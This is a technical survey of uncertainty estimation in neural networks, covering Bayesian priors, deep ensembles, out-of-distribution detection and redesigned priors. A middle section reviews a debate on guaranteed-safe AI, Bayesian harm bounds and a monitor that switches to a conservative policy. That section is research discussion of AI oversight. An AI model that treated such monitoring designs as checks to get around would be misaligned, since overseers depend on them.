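Izmailov and colleagues argue that accuracy under shift and OOD detection need not conflict, and point out that deep ensembles beat a single network on both in the 2019 benchmark. This refutes a universal trade-off between the two aims, but it doesn't contradict the periodic example, because the two papers compare different things. An ensemble and a single network normally share the same prior, and the single network is a weak enough baseline that both measures can improve. D'Angelo and Henning change the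 prior and keep inference exact. They also use "generalisation" differently, to mean prediction on new data from the training distribution. They call prediction under covariate shift a separate problem, in which they say the prior has to specify how to extrapolate because the training data can't.

Their own results on split MNIST provide only mixed support for the conflict. The ReLU kernel was the least accurate and the best at detecting clothing, but the most accurate kernel was slightly better at detecting unseen digits. The accuracies were also too close to establish a trade-off.

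Unlike a periodic prior on a periodic function, some priors can lose uncertainty away from the data without predicting any better there. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) used a one-dimensional regression test to compare ways of representing uncertainty for an agent that seeks out unfamiliar situations. A model with a ReLU network as its prior became confident in the gaps between clusters of data, where its predictions were inaccurate, and so did an ensemble whose members trained on resampled data. A prior built from random features, with a length scale that sets how quickly function values become unrelated with distance, stayed uncertain in the gaps, but its calibration was not uniformly better.

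For image classifiers, there is evidence of a conflict that a change of method can remove. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, compared methods that train a classifier to be uncertain about images of unknown classes, often by showing it examples of such images. The methods that detected unknown classes best were less accurate on noisy images of known classes than an ordinary classifier. In some cases, slight noise lowered accuracy by about 15%. Their theorem gives a lower limit for the loss on corrupted images:

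$$\mathrm{GError}_{\mathrm{COV}}(f) \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{SEM}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(f) - \log K\big]^{1/2} - 2\,d(\mathrm{COV}, \mathrm{SEM})$$

COV stands for corrupted images of known classes and SEM for images of unknown ones. The detection loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$ reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when the network gives each of the $K$ classes the same probability. Reducing this loss raises the lower limit on the error for corrupted images. The last term measures how differently the available networks can behave on the two kinds of image, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the networks and both distributions. If the networks can behave very differently on the two kinds, the last term is large and the inequality imposes no real constraint. Zhang and colleagues argue that the term is limited in practice, because some images of unknown classes closely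 resemble images of known ones.

Their remedy is to train separate measures of uncertainty for detection and for prediction. In their tests, this detected unknown classes better than the other methods did, without losing accuracy on corrupted images. This fits Li and colleagues' view that uncertainty about the label differs from unfamiliarity of the input. When a prediction is reliable but the input is unusual, the first should be low and the second high, which a single number can't represent. The theorem concerns classifiers trained for detection, though, so it gives no direct evidence about a BNN's posterior.

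Raina and Schmah consider BNNs especially valuable for small training sets because BNNs can use prior information about the model. But the periodic example shows that prior information can remove the disagreement a detector needs, even as it makes up for missing data. In Raina and Schmah's experiments with small image datasets, enough disagreement remained for the Bayesian scores to beat the deterministic ones.

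### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The same issue came up in a debate about AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers should prove quantitative safety guarantees for advanced AI systems. This requires a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, has a related research programme in which an AI would estimate a Bayesian posterior over explanations of its data.

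In a forum discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the Bayesian part of Bengio's programme added little. Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the paper with Bengio, replied that a core advantage of Bayesian methods was that they handled out-of-distribution situations more gracefully. Ordinary training keeps one hypothesis, even when several patterns fit the data. Skalse's example was a network that should distinguish types of tank but learns to distinguish night from day. A Bayesian learner would keep both explanations, which might prevent the error or at least expose it.

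Greenblatt asked why a Bayesian model's uncertainty should be reliable out of distribution, since its reliability depends on the prior. With the prior implicit in neural networks, Greenblatt expected the posterior to behave much like an ensemble and to contain many networks with the same spurious correlation. Greenblatt also asked why, if some other prior would do better, one shouldn't regularise an ordinary network to match it.

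Skalse agreed that a Bayesian learner with the neural-network prior should, in the limit, behave much like a large ensemble. Skalse did not claim that Bayesian methods had solved the problem, but thought explicit Bayesian methods might approximate the posterior with far fewer resources than an ensemble, make guarantees easier to prove, or have a prior that people can interpret and change. Greenblatt thought an interpretable model would be useful, but saw no need for it to be Bayesian.

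Greenblatt is right that the reliability of the uncertainty depends on the prior. The periodic example used exact inference, and its confidence outside the data came entirely from the kernel. But the premise both accepted, that the posterior behaves like an ensemble, is doubtful. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the nearly exact posterior performed much worse than a deep ensemble.

Izmailov and colleagues ran an experiment close to the tank example. They altered MNIST's training images so that ten pixels perfectly indicated the digit, then tested networks on images without this clue. Test accuracy was as follows:

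| Method | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 88.7% | 48.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | 73.0% |
| BNN, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | 64.3% |

Averaging over the posterior beat the single network with both architectures, as Skalse would hope. But the ensemble did even better with the convolutional network, which supports Greenblatt's doubt that explicit Bayesian inference adds much and counts against Skalse's remark in the same exchange that ensembles do not help very much in practice. The networks were small and the clue was artificial, and accuracy doesn't show whether disagreement among the networks would have exposed the problem.

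In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computation can bring estimates closer to the true posterior, without needing unlimited data. This addresses the worry about poor approximation but not Greenblatt's question, because the true posterior can be confidently wrong. More relevant to that question is Bengio's proposal to start from a broad prior and act on cautious hypotheses that remain plausible, rather than relying only on the average. In the electricity example, such a system would take the 5% hypothesis seriously even though it barely affects the average prediction.

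Greenblatt objected that a system that is conservative over a million models might never do anything. Skalse answered that models can disagree on details and still agree on what matters. For example, one can be almost certain that a randomly chosen building has a door while giving each floor plan a tiny probability.

Caution helps only if the prior includes a hypothesis that adequately describes the danger. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the paper behind Bengio's argument, points out that the paper states this condition openly but leaves meeting it to future work. The note adds that checking the condition would require the kind of knowledge about the world model that the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, the forum post that presents the paper, describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs", which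 is more modest than a formal proof of safety.

A later defence of the wider proposal, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, relies less on any single prior. It suggests models that can be agnostic about some quantities, for example by giving only an upper limit for a temperature. Such a model of electricity demand could predict ordinary weeks closely and give only a wide range for all others. The defence also recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative policy when they diverge. The monitor could detect a broken pattern even if the model had predicted with certainty that it would continue, but only after an observation had contradicted the model, which is soon enough only where the system can recover from its first mistake.

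## Images of unknown classes: when the models agree

A periodic prior makes a model certain far from its data because the modeller has assumed a pattern. An image classifier can be just as certain about an unfamiliar picture without that assumption, because nothing in its training required it to learn what makes the picture unfamiliar. If the classifier has no label for what a picture shows, the best it can do is flag the picture. Epistemic uncertainty can flag it only if the networks in the posterior make different predictions.

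### Two questions about one picture

Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of the pictures that a classifier will meet come from outside its training distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a particular picture $x$ is one of them are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})}$$

where ID stands for the training distribution. A classifier estimates something else, $p(y \mid x, \text{ID})$, the probability of each label on the assumption that the picture shows a known class. That quantity appears nowhere in the odds. This is why Li and colleagues think that no better scoring rule will repair detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty.

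In one small demonstration, a network trained to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10 confidently labelled many pictures of dogs "truck". Its confidence on dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

Examining a network's internal features does not necessarily help. Another network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost coincided with those for cats because its task did not require it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis method, which uses these features, detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

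### Ambiguous but familiar, certain but unfamiliar

The mismatch produces errors in both directions, and Li and colleagues measured both on networks trained on ImageNet. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. Li and colleagues identified these using human annotations and found that the networks were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet images. They then tested how well detectors could separate these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from a larger parent collection whose classes do not overlap with the usual 1,000. The AUROC was only around 0.6, so the detectors could barely distinguish photographs with several known classes from images of unknown ones.

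They measured the opposite error by setting each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of ordinary images and counting how many unfamiliar ones it accepted. A detector based on the highest class probability accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar images, averaged over 14 models and three OOD datasets. Detectors based on three other scores computed from the networks' outputs accepted more than 60%. On close-ups of striped textures, every method did about as well as guessing.

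BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, gave similar results. It accepted 95% or more of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and 83% to 88% of those in QNLI, built from questions about Wikipedia. The high SNLI figure doesn't necessarily show a failure, because those pairs take the same three labels as the training data and a model can be right to answer them confidently.

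The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. If the goal is to find unreliable predictions, it is reasonable to flag a photograph of both a cat and a dog, since any single label for it is doubtful. Failing to flag a picture of a dog that the models label a truck is a failure whatever the goal.

### More data

All of those tests used single networks, so a Bayesian could object that they mix aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues therefore tested their claim that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a model sees more familiar data. They took fixed features from an ImageNet network, trained a final layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and fitted a Laplace approximation to that layer. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and out-of-distribution detection worsened until it was close to the MAP solution's.

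Jain and Bates provide a rate for this contraction. With $n$ training examples, under standard conditions, the mutual information at a test input is approximately

$$\mathrm{I}(y; w \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k}\frac{\sigma_k^2(x)}{p_k(x)}$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $\sigma_k^2(x)/n$ is the approximate variance of its estimate. Doubling the data halves the epistemic uncertainty at every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training set. The conditions are that the model can represent the truth and that the data can determine its parameters. A final layer on fixed features comes fairly close to meeting the second one, which makes it behave like the model with two hypotheses, where evidence from one region settled the matter everywhere. A full network has far more freedom, so its uncertainty need not vanish so evenly.

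Contraction alone doesn't necessarily harm a ranking, either. If mutual information halves for every input, the AUROC stays the same. But disagreement stops affecting the averaged prediction, whose confidence returns to that of a single network. Li and colleagues' experiment therefore shows a BNN losing its advantage with more data, which is a weaker result than a BNN becoming worse than the model it was meant to improve on.

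### Larger models

Larger networks trained on more varied images learn more features, some of which may happen to distinguish unknown classes from familiar ones. To test how well these features separate the two, Li and colleagues took twelve models and trained an "oracle" for each, a linear classifier given the features of both familiar and OOD images. No real detector has this information. Even for the largest model, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

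They go too far in calling this remainder irreducible. The oracle used only linear boundaries and features from the last layer, so a more flexible detector with access to earlier layers might do better. The gap between the oracle and the best practical detector is harder to dismiss. Much of it arose because most features are irrelevant to any given detection task, and there is no way to tell in advance which ones matter. Using OOD images to choose the best features raised the Mahalanobis method's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But for one transformer, the features best suited to ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs.

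Across 54 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images. The relationship was weaker above about 75% accuracy, where the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the strongest models had been pretrained on the parent collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images, and their detection scores were much higher even though their accuracy was hardly different. They had already learned from the supposedly unknown classes, so their scores are poor evidence of how well models detect classes that really are new.

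### Why averages disagree less

Kirsch suggests a reason why disagreement might shrink as networks grow, starting from how averaging reduces variance. If the members of an ensemble are independent and their predicted probability for a class has variance $v$, the average of $M$ members has variance $v/M$. If members are averaged in groups of ten, the variance between the group averages is therefore a tenth of the variance between members.

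For example, suppose that for an unfamiliar picture, half the networks give class 1 a probability of 1 and the other half give class 2 a probability of 1. The variance of the class 1 probability across networks is 0.25, and the mutual information between the label and the choice of network is 1 bit, the most that two classes allow. If we sort the networks at random into groups of ten and keep only each group's average, the variance falls to 0.025. About two thirds of the groups split 5–5 or 6–4, so most of the averages are similar and give each class a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The mutual information between the label and the choice of group is only 0.08 bits.

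The chain rule for mutual information shows where the rest has gone. Writing $g$ for the group that a network belongs to,

$$\mathrm{I}(y; w \mid x) = \mathrm{I}(y; g \mid x) + \mathrm{I}(y; w \mid g, x)$$

In the example this is $1 = 0.08 + 0.92$. The second term is disagreement within the groups, which an observer who sees only the group averages will count as aleatoric uncertainty. As the groups grow, their averages converge to the same value and the first term goes to zero. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

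However, the average prediction is still 50% for each class, so the total uncertainty is still 1 bit of entropy. A detector that uses this entropy would flag the picture as readily as before, but one that relies on disagreement between the models could no longer flag it.

Kirsch confirmed the effect for groups of networks fitted to four noisy points on a sine curve and for groups of random forests, which average many decision trees, so it is a property of averaging rather than of neural networks in particular. The CIFAR-10 test is harder to interpret as evidence about detection because it divided a fixed set of 24 networks. Groups of twelve left only two averages to compare, and an estimate of disagreement from two predictions is noisy. That noise may explain some of the slow decline in AUROC.

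### Does one large network act as an average?

A further hypothesis is that a wide network is already an "implicit ensemble". Each layer adds up the contributions of many units, which may work like averaging over many smaller networks. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree too much.

Kirsch tested ensembles of ten networks trained on MNIST, multiplying the width of both hidden layers by up to 128. Accuracy stayed between 98% and 99%. The table gives the average mutual information on digits and on pictures of clothing, and the AUROC for telling them apart.

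| Width | Digits | Clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

With wider networks, disagreement shrank by about half on clothing but by three quarters on digits, so the ranking improved. A threshold chosen on a small network would flag far fewer pictures of clothing when applied to a wide one, but choosing a new threshold would give slightly better results than before. The outcome may be worse on CIFAR-10. Kirsch notes that Mohammed Fellaji and Frédéric Pennerath, who discovered the effect independently, saw detection deteriorate significantly in similar ensembles on that dataset.

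To look for the hidden ensemble, Kirsch learned ten masks for one wide MNIST network, each keeping a different part of it. The resulting subnetworks disagreed with each other almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks did. This is suggestive, but the procedure rewarded the masks for being different, and finding ten dissimilar subnetworks does not show that the full network computes their average. The entropy of the extracted ensemble was also a worse detector than that of the original network.

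Many large vision models do some of the averaging explicitly, by taking the mean of their features over a grid of image regions before a linear layer produces the class scores. Without that step, a single ResNet gives up to 49 predictions, one per region. Disagreement among these predictions was somewhat better than the original model's entropy at predicting mistakes on a harder ImageNet test set, but calibration was worse, and Kirsch describes the overall results as mixed. The predictions can disagree because the regions show different things rather than because the data leave the weights uncertain.

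Kirsch says these experiments are consistent with implicit ensembling but do not prove it. Width alone may not remove epistemic uncertainty, because an infinitely wide BNN is a Gaussian process, and its posterior variance doesn't vanish away from the data. If wide networks trained by gradient descent agree more than samples from that posterior would, the cause may be how they are trained.

### What disagreement measures

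Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how, if at all, a deep ensemble's disagreement relates to epistemic uncertainty. Jain and Bates compared this disagreement with the bootstrap, a classical method for estimating how much a result would change with a different sample. They randomly reweighted the training examples, trained an ensemble on each reweighted dataset, and separated disagreement due to the data from disagreement due to random seeds.

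| Dataset | Data component, relative to seeds | Ordinary ensemble, relative to seeds | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The first two columns of numbers are slopes of fitted lines, and the last compares how the ordinary ensemble and the seeds component rank the test examples. An ordinary ensemble therefore captures most of what the bootstrap would find. Jain and Bates proved that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information as the amount of data grows, and they think this explains why deep ensembles work. They acknowledge that the proof's conditions may be unrealistic for deep networks. Their measurements also used ordinary test examples, so they don't show how well an ordinary ensemble matches the bootstrap on unknown classes.

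In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) is far more critical, proving that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data would remove, can contradict its usual measure, mutual information. For example, a model might have to predict labels at two locations after a hidden coin flip. At location 0, labels are random and unrelated to the coin. At location 1, the label shows how the coin landed. If all the training data come from location 0, the label at location 1 has 1 bit of uncertainty, and mutual information counts all of it as epistemic. No amount of data from location 0 would reduce this uncertainty, but one example from location 1 would remove it.

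The example confirms D'Angelo and Henning's point that disagreement can persist with any amount of training data. Li and colleagues' argument from unlimited data therefore needs the extra assumption that familiar images eventually determine the function everywhere. Young also shows that the change between the two situations is gradual. If one training example in 100,000 comes from location 1 and the labels there are wrong 10% of the time, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty would remain even after 78,000 training examples.

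An ensemble's disagreement may not reflect this uncertainty. In the same noisy version of the problem, the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits. For this version, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks to predict the label at location 1 across many simulated datasets, each with its own hidden coin. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. Every network learned to predict 50%, the best available answer, so they agreed almost perfectly even though the uncertainty was entirely removable.

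An image classifier learns from one dataset rather than many simulated ones, so the same collapse may not occur. Young's other case is closer to an ordinary ensemble. In a linear model with more weights than training examples, gradient descent never changes the combinations of weights that the data leave undetermined. If ensemble members start from random weights of scale $\alpha$, their predictions for an input $x$ therefore have variance $\alpha^2 \lVert P x\rVert^2$, where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that lies in those undetermined directions. With a prior of scale $\tau$, the Bayesian variance would be $\tau^2 \lVert P x\rVert^2$. If $\alpha$ is a tenth of $\tau$, the ensemble's variance is 1% of the Bayesian variance.

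This resembles the case of MNIST's black border pixels, with small starting weights in place of weight decay. But the ratio between the ensemble's variance and the exact posterior's is the same for every input, so in this linear model both rank unfamiliar inputs identically. An ensemble's ranking can therefore be useful even when the size of its disagreement is almost arbitrary.

Rügamer examines uncertainty that never reaches the predictions. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one can replace a hidden unit that has input weights $u$ and output weight $a$ by two units with weights scaled by $\sqrt{c}$ and $\sqrt{1-c}$:

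$$\sqrt{c}\,a\,\phi(\sqrt{c}\,u^\top x) + \sqrt{1-c}\,a\,\phi(\sqrt{1-c}\,u^\top x) = a\,\phi(u^\top x)$$

for any $c$ between 0 and 1. The function is unchanged and so is the sum of the squared weights, which means that neither the data nor a Gaussian prior favours one value of $c$ over another. However much data arrives, the posterior stays spread over all of them. Rügamer notes that mutual information can't register this spread, because all these networks make the same predictions.

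The split doesn't change the prediction for any image, unlike the weights on MNIST's border pixels, so it can't cause disagreement that a BNN could use to flag an unknown class.

### Where Bayesian detection helped

The results for small training sets are more favourable to BNNs. Raina and Schmah trained a small variational BNN on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits and averaged the predictions of 500 networks drawn from it. They tested it on images of clothing and on three sets of letters or other characters. The table gives the average AUROC, with the entropy of a single network's prediction as the baseline.

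| Training digits | Accuracy: single network | Accuracy: BNN | AUROC: single network | AUROC: BNN, entropy | AUROC: BNN, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 |

With 500 digits, the single network was an unusually poor baseline, worse than guessing at detection and eight points less accurate than the BNN. The last row is stronger evidence because the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the BNN misranked about 4% of pairs and the single network about 21%. The comparison didn't include a deep ensemble, so the gain could come from averaging in general rather than from anything specifically Bayesian.

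The last column also counts against the most pessimistic reading of Li and colleagues. Mutual information became a better detector as the training set grew tenfold to five thousand digits, although that is still far from unlimited data.

On CIFAR-10, Raina and Schmah used 5,000 images and started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, with a prior centred on those weights. The BNN's entropy gave an average AUROC of 0.912, marginally better than the single network's 0.905. Mutual information, which isolates epistemic uncertainty and is the score that the theory recommends, did far worse, at 0.687. They attribute this to the choice of prior. With the whole of ImageNet, the variational BNN in the 2026 comparison did not beat a single network.

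Their best results came from scores based on the networks' raw outputs, averaged over the posterior. One of these scores is the distance between an image's averaged outputs and those of the nearest training images, so it comes closer to measuring how familiar the image is.

### Using an imperfect detector

Imperfect detectors can still be useful, but their value depends on how rare unfamiliar images are and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 pictures show an unknown class. At the average error rate Li and colleagues found, a detector that accepts 95% of ordinary images flags 495 of them and about 34 of the unknown ones. Roughly one flag in sixteen is correct, and two thirds of the unknown pictures go unflagged.

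A user can lower the threshold to catch more unfamiliar images. With 1,000 training digits, Raina and Schmah's best Bayesian score could flag 95% of them while also flagging 20% of ordinary images. On the same 10,000 pictures, that means 95 correct flags and about 2,000 false ones. This could be worthwhile for a hospital where a specialist can check flagged scans quickly and a missed one may harm a patient. It would be useless for a system that must stop at every flag.

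Li and colleagues considered two more direct approaches. One is to add a class for "anything else" and train the network on examples of it. They tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. The method works when the user knows roughly what kinds of unfamiliar images the network will be given.

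The other approach is to model the distribution of the inputs and flag those with low density. This gives only the denominator of the odds, $p(x \mid \text{ID})$. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging the largest values gives 0.921, because the unfamiliar inputs are shifted in only one direction. In tests on ImageNet features, Li and colleagues also found that detection improved as they deliberately made their density model fit the familiar images less well. A detector therefore needs an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like, which familiar data alone cannot supply.

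## Priors redesigned for shifted inputs

A prior meant to work on unfamiliar inputs needs an assumption about them, just as a detector does. Researchers have tried four ways of building in this assumption: making the model ignore directions in which the training inputs never vary, specifying its functions on a chosen set of inputs, giving it examples of unfamiliar inputs, and letting the prior depend on the test input.

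### Shrinking the weights that the data leave free

Izmailov and colleagues proposed the empirical covariance prior, or EmpCov, to fix weights that keep random values because the training data never constrain them. It is based on the assumption that input changes in directions that never varied in training carry no useful information.

To construct it, one subtracts the average training input from every input and computes the covariance matrix of the results:

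$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top$$

The weights $w^1$ that enter a unit in the first hidden layer then have the prior

$$p(w^1) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps the covariance matrix positive definite. The other layers keep an ordinary Gaussian prior.

If the training inputs never vary along a direction $c$ of length 1, then $x_i^\top c = 0$ for every centred input, so $\Sigma c = 0$. The prior variance of the weights along $c$ is

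$$c^\top(\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)\,c = \epsilon$$

Along a principal component of the training inputs with variance $\sigma_k^2$, the prior variance of the weights is $\alpha\sigma_k^2 + \epsilon$. In directions where the training inputs are constant, this is just $\epsilon$. The posterior still equals the prior in those directions, but the prior now keeps the weights close to zero, where the MAP solution puts them.

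In the earlier example of 100 permanently black pixels, noise of standard deviation 3 added variance of 9 to a hidden unit's input. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$ in place of a prior variance of 0.01, the added variance falls to 0.09. For a convolutional network, the prior uses the covariance of the image patches that the filters are applied to, instead of that of whole images.

Izmailov and colleagues defend computing a prior from the training set as legitimate because it uses only the inputs, whereas "empirical Bayes" methods also fit the prior to the labels.

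### Gains, and the limits of variance as a guide

EmpCov improved accuracy on most of the shifts for a fully connected network trained on MNIST and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Both networks became competitive with deep ensembles, especially on images from a different source. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, EmpCov was the only BNN variant that consistently matched the ensemble on log-likelihood and calibration.

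EmpCov had more mixed results with a convolutional network on MNIST. It raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, but it did little for brightened or foggy digits and slightly lowered accuracy on striped ones.

On CIFAR-10, the BNN with EmpCov still did worse than the MAP solution when the corruption lowered the images' contrast. This is probably because EmpCov suppresses the response to unusually large differences between pixels, and lowering the contrast makes pixels more alike.

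*Robustness to Corruption in Pre-Trained Bayesian Neural Networks* reports that ShiftMatch, a method inspired by EmpCov, outperformed EmpCov on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, though ShiftMatch used a batch of corrupted test images. The paper also describes ShiftMatch as perhaps the first Bayesian method to convincingly outperform ordinary deep ensembles, which suggests that EmpCov had at best matched them.

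The prior uses variance to determine which directions matter, and it strongly suppresses those with low variance. If one principal component has a tenth of another's standard deviation, it contributes a hundredth as much variance to a hidden unit's input under an ordinary Gaussian prior. Under EmpCov (ignoring $\epsilon$), it contributes a ten-thousandth as much, because the weights shrink along with the inputs.

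That is unhelpful if the informative features vary little. Izmailov and colleagues give the example of digits written on different wallpapers, where most of the variance may come from the wallpaper. They therefore also tried priors in which the variance falls by a fixed factor from one principal component to the next, whatever the components' actual variances. A faster decline helped with Gaussian noise and with digits crossed by a zigzag line, but hurt on shifted and foggy digits.

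In the Shift-MNIST dataset, ten added pixels reveal the digit during training but not at test time, which makes them a misleading high-variance feature.

| Prior or method | Fully connected: accuracy | log-likelihood | Convolutional: accuracy | log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN, Gaussian prior | 90.8% | −0.598 | 64.3% | −1.326 |
| BNN, EmpCov | 87.0% | −1.146 | 64.4% | −1.450 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.7% | −0.527 | 73.0% | −1.041 |

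EmpCov made no real difference to the convolutional network's accuracy and made the fully connected network worse. The added pixels vary a great deal in training and dominate the largest principal components, so EmpCov gives them larger weights, and the prediction changes more when the clue disappears. EmpCov protects against variation that appears only at test time, but here variation that the network relied on disappears.

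### A prior for changes in brightness

A separate prior from the same paper deals with brightness and fog. Since these corruptions shift a convolutional filter's output in proportion to the sum of its weights, the sum-filter prior favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero:

$$p(w) \propto \mathcal{N}(w \mid 0, \alpha^2 I)\times \mathrm{Laplace}\Big(\sum_{r,s} w_{rs}\ \Big|\ 0, \gamma^2\Big)$$

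Izmailov and colleagues applied the prior only to the first layer. It greatly improved accuracy on brightened and foggy digits, and with it the convolutional BNN matched or beat MAP on every MNIST-C corruption except impulse noise and Canny edges. It did not help with stronger Gaussian noise, a problem EmpCov had partly fixed. In a fully connected network, it helped only with fog and brightness.

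Its assumption, that the overall brightness of a patch should not matter, is narrower than EmpCov's. This is reasonable for handwritten digits but would be a poor choice for judging whether a photograph was taken by day or by night.

### Specifying functions on a chosen set of inputs

EmpCov is still specified directly on the weights. The alternative is to fit the weight prior to a Gaussian process with suitable behaviour, as Sendera and colleagues did. *The Ridgelet Prior* (Matsubara, Oates and Briol, 2020) constructs a prior of this kind. It proves that a BNN can approximate any Gaussian process with a sufficiently regular covariance function, and gives error bounds that hold for networks of finite size. In proof-of-concept regression experiments, the ridgelet prior could outperform an unstructured one when a suitable Gaussian process was available.

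D'Angelo and Henning point out that this and similar methods enforce the chosen behaviour only on inputs that the modeller specifies. They illustrate this with a network of 3,000 tanh units, whose ridgelet prior matches a Gaussian process within a limited interval.

A tanh network can't reproduce an RBF process over the whole line, whatever its prior. Every tanh unit levels off far from the origin, so each function drawn from the prior becomes flat there. One observation far out then fixes the function's value at all points farther in the same direction. Under an RBF kernel, the variance would return to its prior level.

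A large enough set of inputs will include the unfamiliar ones. But numerical methods enforce the match at a finite number of sample points, and images have too many dimensions for those points to cover the space. For an MNIST image, a grid with only two brightness levels per pixel has $2^{784}$ points, or about $10^{236}$. In practice, the modeller has to guess which inputs will matter. D'Angelo and Henning compare this guess to choosing out-of-distribution examples for training, though they don't count it as a defect of the methods.

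### Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, made that choice explicitly. They suspected that BNNs lagged behind the best non-Bayesian detectors because those detectors were trained with OOD examples. One of these, Outlier Exposure, trains an ordinary network to give every class the same probability on a collection of outliers.

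Strictly speaking, the proposal adds data and a likelihood for them, and leaves the prior over weights alone. But if $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$ is the collection of outliers, then

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,\big[\,p(\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}\mid w)\,p(w)\,\big]$$

and the expression in brackets plays the part of a new prior for the original training data. Kristiadi and colleagues considered treating the outlier term as part of the prior but decided against it, partly because data-dependent priors are controversial and partly because it complicates variational inference. They tested four likelihoods:

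- **None class.** The network has an additional class, and every outlier belongs to it.
- **Soft labels.** Every label is a set of probabilities. An outlier's label gives each class the same probability, and the likelihood is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over such sets.
- **Mixed labels.** Ordinary images keep the usual likelihood, and only outliers have soft labels.
- **Outlier Exposure as a likelihood.** Each outlier appears once with every possible label.

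The last method works because contradictory labels penalise confidence. With two classes, an outlier given both labels contributes a factor of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ to the likelihood if the network assigns each class 50%. If the network assigns one class 90%, the factor is 0.09, and at 99% it is about 0.01.

The outliers were ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The next table gives the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that each detector wrongly accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of ordinary inputs. Each percentage is an average over six OOD test sets not used in training.

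| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 17.7 | 52.4 | 81.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 10.6 | 32.3 | 73.3 |
| Outlier Exposure, single network | 5.4 | 22.8 | 54.0 |
| Laplace | 19.4 | 53.6 | 81.3 |
| Laplace, none class | 6.6 | 20.1 | 47.4 |
| Laplace, soft labels | 2.2 | 38.5 | 60.9 |
| Laplace, mixed labels | 5.5 | 21.8 | 52.5 |
| Laplace, Outlier Exposure likelihood | 5.4 | 23.3 | 53.9 |
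| Deep ensemble, none class | not reported | 17.0 | 44.4 |

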